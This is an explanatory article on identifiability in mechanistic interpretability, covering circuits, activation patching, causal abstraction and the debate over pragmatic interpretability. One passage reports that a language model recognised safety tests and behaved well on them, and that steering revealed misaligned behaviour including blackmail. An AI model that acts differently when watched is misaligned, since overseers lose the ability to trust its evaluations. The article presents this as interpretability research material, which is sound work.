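# Identifiability in mechanistic interpretability: when an explanation of a neural network needs to be unique

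## What an identifiable explanation of a neural network is

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains what a neural network does by the computation inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training rather than a programmer's design, so the people who build one can read every number it computes and still not know what algorithm it runs. An explanation is a simpler account of the computation that states which algorithm runs and where in the network it runs. The explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and the assumptions behind it. Often several explanations fit, and they disagree with each other. Anyone using one to change a model's behaviour or judge whether the model is safe then has to ask whether a rival explanation would have led to a different decision.

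### Inside the network

When a network processes an input, each of its units computes a number, called an activation. A transformer, the design behind current language models, first turns the text into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Each layer then adds to these vectors through two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its result back, so one can draw the network as a graph with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

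A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers credit with some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The paper adds that a circuit in this sense is partly a product of the method, because it varies with how researchers draw the graph, select the edges and score the result.

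Nodes and edges still need to be given a meaning. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so most researchers now look for features, which are directions or small subspaces in the space of activations that each stand for one property of the input or output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a feature's strength must predict whether a concept is present, and changing the feature must change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few of them, h ≈ α1·φ1 + α2·φ2 + …, where each φ is a direction and each α is its strength. Adding a direction to the activations while the model runs may push the behaviour one way or the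 other, and a vector used like this is called a steering vector.

Researchers have found a direction that steers language models towards or away from refusing a request. This does not establish that the direction is how the model represents refusal, because, as Barez and colleagues caution, undiscovered structures may also have a causal role in refusal.

Steering is one case of an intervention, which means changing or removing an activation and observing what happens to the output. The workhorse is activation patching. Take a sentence that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use as an example: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right next word is "Mary". Now make Mary the giver, so that the right next word is "John". Patching takes three runs:

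1. Run the model on the original sentence and store all activations.
2. Run it on the altered sentence.
3. Run it once more on one of the two sentences, but swap in a single component's activation from the other run.

If replacing a component's activation with the one from the altered sentence spoils the answer to the original, the component was necessary, at least in that setting. If putting its activation from the original sentence into the altered run restores the answer, that is evidence of sufficiency. Researchers can also remove a component by setting its activation to zero (zero ablation), or replace the activation with an average. The choice of method can change the conclusion. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling, which puts in activations from other inputs, gave completely different results for the same neurons.

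### What runs, where it runs, and how to search for both

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where". In their example of a vision network that recognises rectangles, the "what" might be an algorithm that detects edges, then right angles, and then checks that there are four right angles. The "where" consists of the modules that carry out each step and a mapping, which is a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's terms. For example, the rule might translate an activation above some threshold as "right angle present". A good mapping is consistent, meaning that running a piece of the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then running the matching piece of the algorithm.

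Nobody can try every algorithm in every part of a large network, so researchers start from one end or the other.

One strategy looks for the circuit first and interprets it afterwards; Méloux and colleagues call it where-then-what. The researcher patches or removes components, keeps those that matter, and checks that the remaining circuit still behaves like the whole model. The usual score is faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as

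f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to the altered prompt, C is the circuit, N the full network, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. Suppose m is 5 for the full network, 1 for the empty one and 4.6 for the circuit. Then f = 3.6/4 = 0.9, and the circuit recovers nine tenths of the effect. What remains is to say what the circuit computes, for instance by looking at which inputs activate each part most strongly.

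The opposite strategy, what-then-where, starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network's activations for a place where it might run. It is based on causal abstraction, a formal relation in which interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects. XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows how the test works. One algorithm for XOR computes OR (is at least one input 1?) and NAND (are they not both 1?), then outputs 1 if both intermediate values are 1. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain neuron holds the OR value. The researcher can take the neuron's activation from the run on (1, 0), where OR is 1, and put it into the run on (0, 0), where OR is 0. Making the same change to OR in the algorithm flips its output from 0 to 1, because NAND is already 1. If the researcher is right, the network's output should flip too. There are four possible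 inputs and so sixteen ordered pairs of them. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. With real models, researchers estimate it from a sample of pairs.

Exact causal abstraction either holds or fails. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this leaves no place for an explanation that is better than another but imperfect, or for one that covers only part of what a model does. A score such as IIA allows for degrees, but there is still no systematic way to decide which algorithms to propose, so a rival algorithm can be missed because nobody proposed it.

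### Identifiability in statistics

Faithfulness and IIA both score a given explanation, but they don't show whether another explanation would score equally well. In statistics, this is a problem of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data (θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′). If two values give the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them.

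Suppose an analyst wants to fit y = b1·x1 + b2·x2 to a table with two inputs, x1 and x2, and an outcome y. In every row, x2 equals x1 and y equals 3·x1. Any pair of coefficients that adds up to 3 then fits perfectly, including (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5).

| Coefficients (b1, b2) | y when x1 = x2 = 2 | Change in y if both inputs rise by 1 | Change in y if x1 alone rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
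| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

As long as x1 and x2 stay equal, the pairs make identical predictions and the analyst can use any of them. Their predictions differ once x1 is raised alone. The data identify only the sum of the coefficients, which is 3, and more rows with x1 equal to x2 would not identify the individual coefficients.

The pairs that add up to 3 form an equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. Whether its size is a problem depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the analyst's question. If the analyst wants to know how much the output changes when both inputs rise by one unit, every pair gives the answer 3, so it doesn't matter which pair is right. But the pairs give different answers for the effect of x1 alone, which could be any number.

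An analyst who needs a single pair can get one by adding evidence or making an assumption. One new row with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 is enough evidence here, because y then equals b1. Assuming that x2 has no effect leaves (3, 0), but if that assumption is false, the answer is wrong and the analyst cannot detect the error from the table. Preferences for tidy solutions are also assumptions. Minimising the sum of squared coefficients gives (1.5, 1.5), while minimising the number of non-zero coefficients leaves both (3, 0) and (0, 3). Software that applies the squares rule prints one pair without indicating that there were others.

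Interpretability methods also depend on assumptions, and *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in the field, tries to state them. According to the paper, activation patching requires assuming that the components under study include all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the chosen metric captures the property of interest. Using SAEs requires assuming that the dictionary recovers the model's real features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. The well-known papers it discusses mostly left such assumptions unstated. "Identifiable" therefore always means identifiable given certain evidence and assumptions.

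### Which explanations are in conflict

Méloux and colleagues introduced the question to mechanistic interpretability by asking whether the field's tests guarantee a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour. They found that the tests do not, under either search strategy, in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Earlier work had tended to refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour without arguing that there was only one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* has since studied the question in pre-trained language models.

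Two explanations of a neural network can differ without competing. "The network checks whether exactly one input is on" and "the network computes OR and NAND and combines them" can both be true of an XOR network, because the second only adds detail. Likewise, an account of how a language model picks the right name in a sentence does not compete with an account of how the same model adds numbers. Philosophers of science who defend explanatory pluralism point to cases like these, where explanations coexist because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible when they have the same target and simplify in the same way but name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places in the network.

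XOR gives examples of each. Instead of OR and NAND, a network could compute "x1 but not x2" and "x2 but not x1" and output 1 if either holds. Both algorithms give the same output on every input, but their intermediate values can differ. On input (1, 1), these values are 1 and 0 for the OR-and-NAND algorithm, and 0 and 0 for the alternative. The location of a computation can vary too. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network with three neurons in its first hidden layer and tested the OR-and-NAND algorithm on it. NAND had to be in one particular neuron, but OR could be in either of the other two, and both placements passed the alignment test.

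Disagreement about location is sometimes less serious. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits for a simple copying task from Pythia open language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits had different edges, but edges particular to one circuit also helped on inputs that had produced other circuits, and swapping internal activations between the conditions did no damage. The researchers concluded that the extraction method was sampling from an equivalence class of subgraphs that all do the same computation. They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. By the definition above, these circuits conflict because they locate the computation in different places. That conflict matters to someone who plans to edit the model at one of those places, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the model copies from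 the prompt or recalls from memory.

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from differences that the researcher has declared harmless in advance. Méloux and colleagues, for example, do not count two explanations as distinct when the only difference is that the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. The researcher has to declare these differences before seeing the rival explanations, because afterwards they could dismiss any inconvenient rival by calling its differences harmless.

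### Two reasons why several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability that are easy to confuse. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to tell the candidate explanations apart. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour.

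In an example of underspecification, a researcher looks for the direction in a model's activations that represents French, using French test prompts that all come from legal documents and English ones that all come from casual chat. A direction that tracks formality will sort these prompts as well as one that tracks French, so a perfect score does not show which one the researcher has found. The regression with x1 = x2 has the same problem. The network may still represent French unambiguously, since the problem is the choice of prompts. Adding a few casual French messages would distinguish the two directions.

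In the paper's example of overdetermination, an input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X. Suppose a researcher tests each candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. Y still equals X whether the circuit contains only A, only B, or both, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Asking for the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A alone and B alone. Because the two nodes play symmetrical parts, no preference for simplicity that treats them alike can choose between them. Removing nodes one at a time from the full system is even more misleading. Y does not change when either node is removed, so a careless researcher would conclude that neither does anything.

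Different interventions can rule out two of the three circuits. If X is 0 and we force A to 1, the full system outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B does not include A, so it predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes. Testing more inputs could not have ruled out any of the circuits, because X has just two values and all three circuits are right on both.

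*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends narrowing the class of admissible explanations when the problem is underspecification, and asking richer questions about the network, usually through more targeted interventions, when it is overdetermination. The distinction is less sharp in practice, since better data would also resolve the French example, and a researcher who finds two circuits with equal scores does not yet know which problem they have. The two cases still differ, because better evidence would show that the formality direction was wrong as an account of French, while the circuit with only A was correct but incomplete. The right interventions to try were obvious in the two-node system. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in some contexts, or only after someone has removed the main one, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an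 open problem.

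## Arguments for and against requiring a single explanation

Finding several explanations for one behaviour is a problem only if there should have been one. Researchers often write as though there should, usually without saying why. One can reconstruct an argument for it:

1. On a given input, the network runs one definite computation.
2. A correct explanation describes that computation.
3. Two incompatible descriptions of one computation cannot both be correct.
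4. The field's tests have passed pairs of incompatible explanations.
5. So the tests have passed incorrect explanations, and they are too weak to show that an explanation is correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Experiments on small networks support the premise about the tests, so the disagreement is over what networks compute and what explanations describe. The conclusion also concerns only correctness. A test that cannot establish that an explanation is correct may still establish that it predicts well on certain inputs.

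### Does a network run one algorithm?

A neural network's computation is unique at the level of weights and activations. Running the same network twice on the same input produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. But an explanation names an algorithm, and to get from activations to an algorithm, someone has to choose which activations to group together and which differences between their values to ignore.

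A network for XOR with two hidden neurons shows how much the arithmetic settles. It computes

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2.

The table lists these values next to the intermediate values of the two XOR algorithms from the previous section.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y | OR, NAND | "x1 but not x2", "x2 but not x1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
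| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

One researcher might say that h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 detects whether both are, and the network subtracts 2 from the count if so. Another might translate any h1 above 0.5 as "OR is 1" and any h2 below 0.5 as "NAND is 1", and say that the network runs the OR-and-NAND algorithm. If we replace h1 in the run on (1, 0) with its value from the run on (1, 1), which is 2, the output becomes 2, as the counting account predicts. The OR-and-NAND account predicts 1, which is right only if the researcher treats every output above 0.5 as a 1. Both accounts are true of the network, but the OR-and-NAND account ignores the difference between an h1 of 1 and an h1 of 2.

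The hidden neurons have the same activations on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no rule for translating them can recover "x1 but not x2", which differs between those inputs. This rules out the algorithm in the last column as an account of the hidden layer, but still leaves more than one true description of the layer.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects to the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. It discusses feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder returns a few coarse features or many fine ones depending on the settings a researcher chooses. Nobody has a principled way to decide between them, which looks like a failure if one list of features is the real one. Biologists, however, don't expect a mechanism to have a single correct level of description. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism,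 and is itself produced by a smaller mechanism made of ion channels. Williams and colleagues hold that neither level is more real, and that which one matters depends on the goals of the research.

That works for the counting and OR-and-NAND accounts, but not for rival accounts at the same level of detail, which Méloux and colleagues call incompatible. They found a small XOR network in which two candidate algorithms each had perfect IIA. A defender of uniqueness will say that at least one is wrong and that IIA failed to detect it. The alternative is that the network contains both sets of causes and effects, much as the two-node system in the previous section contains two sufficient circuits. In that system, "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true, while "A is the whole mechanism" and "B is the whole mechanism" contradict each other and are both false. According to *Position*,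 activation patching supports only the weaker claim, that a circuit is sufficient, though researchers often report its results as the stronger one.

It is safe to assume that a network performs one definite computation if "computation" means its weights and activations. If it means an algorithm, a researcher also has to fix a level of detail and make the claim about the whole mechanism, and the assumption could still be wrong for that network.

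One argument that the tests are too weak holds even if trained networks have no unique explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which standard methods, including causal abstraction, returned plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have no learned mechanism to find, so a test that accepts such explanations is too weak.

The argument for uniqueness draws on realism, the view that a network implements one particular algorithm whether or not anyone ever finds it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leans towards pragmatism, but argues that realists need identifiability too, because a researcher who claims that some algorithm is the true one needs evidence that singles it out. This seems right about what a researcher is entitled to assert, but it doesn't settle what exists, since a network could run one algorithm that no feasible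 experiment can distinguish from others. A realist can therefore give up on finding a unique explanation without giving up realism, and can still assert whatever the explanations that fit the evidence share, such as the place of NAND in the three-neuron network of the previous section.

### Reasons that do not depend on realism

Someone who doesn't care which algorithm is the true one may still want a single explanation, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on a new one. In the previous section's example, the directions for formality and French disagree on a casual French message. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that nothing limits how far such explanations can diverge on unseen data, and that choosing one relies on a preference that researchers rarely validate.

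Failures of roughly this kind are common. *Position* mentions model edits that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt, and classifiers trained on activations that fail on new kinds of data. Rival explanations are only one possible cause. Even a unique explanation of the tested behaviour would mislead if the network used a different mechanism on other inputs. Uniqueness also isn't always necessary for correct predictions, because two explanations may disagree about the inside of the network and still agree on every input the user will ever meet. A user who wants to predict new cases needs the surviving explanations to agree about those cases.

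The other practical reason is that findings should accumulate across studies. Suppose one laboratory reports that a behaviour depends on a certain attention head, and a second names a different head. If their method picks an arbitrary member of an equivalence class, the two reports may not conflict, and a third laboratory can't tell whether there is a contradiction to resolve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem in neuroscience, citing a study in which research groups analysed the same dataset with the same question in mind and got different results. But findings can accumulate without every study ending in one explanation. If both laboratories reported all the heads that would pass their tests, a reader could compare the two lists.

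Besides these two reasons, part of the expectation of uniqueness is psychological, according to Méloux and colleagues. People prefer accounts that join separate observations into one narrative, and they want a definite answer that ends the inquiry, which psychologists call a need for cognitive closure. Two conflicting explanations frustrate that need, but the frustration isn't evidence about the network. One way to tell which motive is at work is to ask whether any prediction, comparison or decision would change if the rival explanation were true. If none would, the rival only makes the explanation less satisfying.

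### Explanations as answers to questions

Some philosophers think that explaining something takes more than describing it correctly. Under Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory of explanation, published in 1980, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the right answer depends on what the person asking has in mind. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, illustrates this with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer is that nobody else was there. If it is on "apple", a good answer is that there was pie as well, but Adam is watching his diet. The first answer rules out somebody else eating the apple, and the second rules out Adam eating something else.

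The same thing can happen with a language model. Someone who asks why the model completed a sentence with "Mary" may mean "rather than John", in which case the answer is the mechanism that tracks who gave the apple to whom. If they mean "rather than a word like *the*", the answer is the mechanism that signals that a name should come next. Two researchers who publish different circuits for "Mary" may have answered different questions, so they can both be right. But if both were explaining why the model chose "Mary" rather than "John", their explanations still conflict.

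Peter Achinstein, whom Méloux and colleagues cite beside van Fraassen as a source of the pragmatic stance, also ties explanation to the people involved. He treats explaining as something a speaker does for an audience, and an explanation that serves one audience well may be useless to another. Angela Potochnik's pluralism starts instead from the complexity of the world. No single account can cover all of it, so scientists simplify, and the right simplification depends on their purpose. Two models of the same system may then make contradictory simplifying assumptions and still each serve their purpose well. On this view, a researcher who wants to control a neural network's output and one who wants to know how it will generalise have no reason to expect the same explanation.

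These arguments do not make every explanation acceptable. Räz thinks that interpretability should allow some dependence on context and audience, but that its objectivity is threatened by explanations that depend entirely on the person receiving them and by explanations that are not true. He doubts that anyone can avoid either threat completely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a neural network has no single correct explanation, but that once researchers have chosen what to explain, what form the explanation may take and how to measure its errors, it is an objective question which explanation does best. Two explanations can still tie for best. Pragmatism and pluralism therefore show why answers to different questions need not compete, but they do not help someone who has two equally good answers to the same question.

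### Rivals that no evidence can separate

One can also accept that the rival explanations answer the same question and argue that science has always tolerated this. Philosophers speak of underdetermination when incompatible theories fit all the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, they say, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If physicists can accept both formulations, perhaps interpretability researchers can accept several circuits.

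A mass m on a spring of stiffness k has position x and velocity v. The Lagrangian formulation describes its state by x and v. It uses the function L = ½mv² − ½kx² and the rule of motion d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x, which gives mass times acceleration = −kx. The Hamiltonian formulation describes the state by x and the momentum p. It uses the function H = p²/2m + ½kx² and the rules dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx, which together also give mass times acceleration = −kx. The two formulations are related by p = mv and H = pv − L. Every pair (x, v) corresponds to exactly one pair (x, p), so any statement about the spring in one formulation can be translated into the other.

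For systems like this one, the two look much more like forms of one theory than like competitors. Some philosophers of physics disagree because they think the formulations attribute different structure to the world, so the question is still open. But the two formulations can be translated completely into each other, unlike the XOR algorithms. In the table above, OR and NAND are both 1 on (1, 0) and on (0, 1), while the values of the other algorithm differ between those inputs. The other algorithm's values are both 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), while the values of OR and NAND differ between those inputs. Neither set of intermediate values therefore determines the other. Also, no experiment on the spring favours Hamilton over Lagrange, whereas interventions inside a network can sometimes show that one of two algorithms is wrong.

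The mechanics example therefore supports accepting multiple explanations only when they translate into each other completely. *Position* makes the same point with Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry, and connects it to structuralism, the view that science gives us knowledge of relations and not of things in themselves. A researcher who holds this view can treat translatable explanations as one and ask only whether the evidence determines what they have in common. Which explanation to use can still depend on the purpose. If two sets of features are rotations of each other, they contain the same information, but changing one feature in the first set generally means changing several in the second, so someone who plans to edit individual features needs to know which set to use.

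Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism allows for rival explanations that can't be translated into one another. On this view, one accepts a theory because it gets the observable facts right and stays neutral about whatever lies behind them. *Position* sketches a version for interpretability, in which a researcher uses the features of an SAE to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. This position is respectable, but it is demanding for neural networks because a researcher with full access can record and change every activation. An explanation must therefore also get the effects of interventions right, and many rivals will fail to do so.

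The best argument for accepting more than one explanation may be practical. Méloux and colleagues note that many interpretability questions are computationally hard, and suggest that this may leave explanations underdetermined. An experiment that would distinguish two competing explanations could exist but require too much computation to find.

### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

Some researchers have built a programme on the idea that usefulness matters most. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025, announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts with an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, which it calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models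 that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe that they had come closer to the North Star.

The change came from disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well a few features could reconstruct the activations. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a better score meant. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

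Google DeepMind's example of good work is a safety test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well on them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding can be enough. Its programme still allows understanding as a goal. A researcher can turn a hypothesis about a mechanism into a proxy task by predicting what an intervention will do, or by trying to extract a hidden goal that somebody else has trained into a model.

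Shruti Joshi and colleagues reply in *Position* that this criterion still depends on identifiability, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. They argue that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that it carries over only if the proxy rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They cite the same weakness of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data as evidence that the training data did not determine which features should generalise, and think that attention to identifiability would have made the failure predictable.

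Google DeepMind concedes much of this. It warns in the post that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would pass its benchmark but miss strategic deception, and it tells researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from the goal. The post also includes a case that fits the reply well. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but did not bring out the blackmail that other steering had produced. Vectors that were equivalent on the easy measure therefore differed from the others on the question the researchers cared about.

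Still, the reply doesn't show that an explanation must be unique. It requires a proxy to rule out explanations that would fail on the real goal, but any number that would succeed can remain, however much they disagree about the inside of the network. The reply is also too strong when the proxy is a representative sample of the real goal. If a monitor works on a random sample of the conversations it will handle, one can expect it to work on the rest without knowing why it works. The reply is more persuasive in AI safety, where the real goal often concerns future models or rare situations that nobody can sample.

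The argument is weaker as a case for requiring a unique explanation. A unique explanation of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests wouldn't show that its successor recognises them in the same way. *Position* itself says that the practical question is whether the assumptions behind a guarantee of identifiability hold once the model is in use. The theory can offer a list of assumptions to check and a prediction of what will go wrong if one of them is false. This is useful, but it doesn't replace tests on new models. The failure of the SAE classifiers also doesn't prove that they used the wrong features, since the relation between the features and the labels may have changed with the data. Google DeepMind's team had expected the classifiers to generalise, and learned from proxy tasks that they didn't.

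Proxy tasks need controls too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if nobody compares the result with a suitable baseline or estimates the uncertainty. For example, the 8% figure shows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave outside a test only if the vector worked by removing the recognition of tests, and not by pushing the model towards bad behaviour in some other way. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. An auditor can investigate them without first finding the one correct account of how the model recognises a test, for instance by checking whether unrelated vectors of the same size raise the rate as much.

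## Stating the purpose of an explanation before judging it

Whether a rival explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for, so the purpose has to be precise enough to test. "Understanding refusal" is too vague because it could mean predicting which requests a language model will refuse, finding the components that produce the refusals, or making the model refuse more often. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to state a purpose exactly.

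### The parts of a task

The paper calls a purpose in this exact form an interpretability task. It consists of:

- μ, a distribution over queries. A query is any well-defined question about the network, such as "How often does it refuse these prompts?" or "What would it output if this activation were zero?" Queries that matter more get more weight.
- ℰ, the class of admissible explanations. This might be every circuit built from attention heads, or every linear classifier on one layer's activations.
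- D, an error measure for the distance between an explanation's answer to a query and the network's real answer.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = 𝔼_{q∼μ}[ D(q(N), S_e(q)) ],

where N is the network, q(N) is the real answer to query q, S_e(q) is the answer that e predicts, and 𝔼 is the average over queries from μ. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest risk, leaving aside differences already declared harmless. The lowest risk need not be zero. If it is high, even the best admissible explanation is poor, and it is no comfort that there is only one.

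Familiar scores such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) have the same form. For IIA, μ gives equal weight to every swap of activations between two inputs, and ℰ contains the possible ways of matching the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. D is 0 if the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap and 1 if they don't. The risk is 1 − IIA, so if the outputs matched on 14 of the 16 swaps in the XOR test, the IIA would be 0.875 and the risk would be 0.125. Researchers who report only an IIA have still made all these choices, but the reader has to reconstruct them.

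The purposes of an explanation differ mostly in the queries people use it to answer. Describing what a network normally does involves queries about its behavior without interventions. Prediction involves queries about new inputs, and control involves queries about what happens after somebody changes an activation.

### The two-pathway system again

In an earlier example, nodes A and B each copy an input X, and the output is Y = A OR B. The admissible explanations are four circuits: A alone, B alone, both nodes, and the empty circuit. Nodes outside a circuit are set to zero. Suppose X equals 1 on half of the inputs, and let D be the share of inputs on which a circuit gives the wrong output.

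If the only query is what the system outputs without intervention, the three circuits that contain at least one node all have a risk of 0, so the task is not identifiable. The empty circuit always outputs 0 and has a risk of 0.5.

Now suppose the purpose also includes interventions on single nodes, with five equally weighted queries. A circuit predicts that forcing a node outside it changes nothing.

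| Query | Real output | A alone | B alone | Both nodes | Empty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| Force A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X | 0 |
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| Force B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Most wrong entries are wrong for one of the two inputs and have a loss of 0.5. The empty circuit outputs 0, so it has a loss of 1 where the real output is always 1. Only the circuit with both nodes now has the lowest risk, so the task is identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that this holds whenever all five queries have some weight, equal or not, and X is not constant. For example, the risk of A alone is at least the weight on "force B to 1" multiplied by the probability that X is 0.

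### From a unique explanation to a unique answer

An explanation with a modest purpose is less likely to be unique, because fewer queries rule out fewer alternatives. Let Z(μ) be the set of explanations that are correct on every query in μ. If μ′ contains all the queries in μ and some more, then Z(μ′) ⊆ Z(μ), because any explanation that is correct on the longer list is also correct on the shorter one. Removing queries can therefore enlarge the set of exact fits but never shrink it. In the table, going from five queries to one enlarges the set from one circuit to three. This result assumes that at least one admissible explanation fits exactly. When all of them are approximations, changing the weights on the queries can also change which one fits best.

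A stated purpose also helps by changing what has to be unique. If a person has only one question, only its answer has to be unique, and rival explanations can give the same answer, as the regression coefficients did about raising both inputs. In the terms of *Position*, the evidence identifies an estimand if the estimand has the same value for every explanation in the equivalence class.

Suppose an engineer wants to switch off the two-pathway system's behaviour but has only observed the system without intervening, so three circuits remain possible. If the engineer sets both nodes to zero, all three circuits predict that the output will always be 0, so the engineer doesn't need to know which circuit is right. If the engineer sets only A to zero, the circuit with A alone predicts that the output will stop, while the other two predict no change. The effect of setting only A to zero is therefore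 not identified, and the engineer needs another experiment before relying on that plan.

The agreement can mislead if the list of admissible explanations is incomplete. If a third node, C, also copied X and nobody had included it, all three circuits would still predict success, but the plan would fail. Researchers rarely know the whole equivalence class for a large network. Finding two explanations that fit the evidence and disagree about the answer shows that the evidence doesn't identify it, but if the few known explanations agree, the answer might still be wrong.

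The engineer could also have set both nodes to zero and observed the result. When a query is easy to run on the real network, nobody needs an explanation to answer it. Explanations are useful for queries that are too numerous, too rare or too dangerous to run, which are also the queries where we have to worry that rival explanations disagree.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Researchers can easily collect evidence about one query and then make a claim about another. *Position*, by Shruti Joshi and colleagues, distinguishes such queries using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. In the paper's running example, refusal, let h be the activations at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

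| Rung | Question | Quantity | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | p(y given h), compared with p(y) | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | p(y given do(h := h̃)), compared with p(y) | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
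| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt x₀. Would it have refused if its activations had been h̃? | y for x₀, with h replaced by h̃ | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

The notation do(h := h̃) means setting the activations h to h̃ directly, as in activation patching, rather than using an input that produces them. Results on one rung do not establish claims on a higher one. For example, an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both h and the decision to refuse. The activations would then predict refusal very well, but replacing them could still have no effect on refusal.

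Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half can be read as claims on a higher rung than their evidence supports. This was a pilot study, and the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. The study shows that readers often cannot tell from the wording which estimand a result is about, not that half of the findings are wrong.

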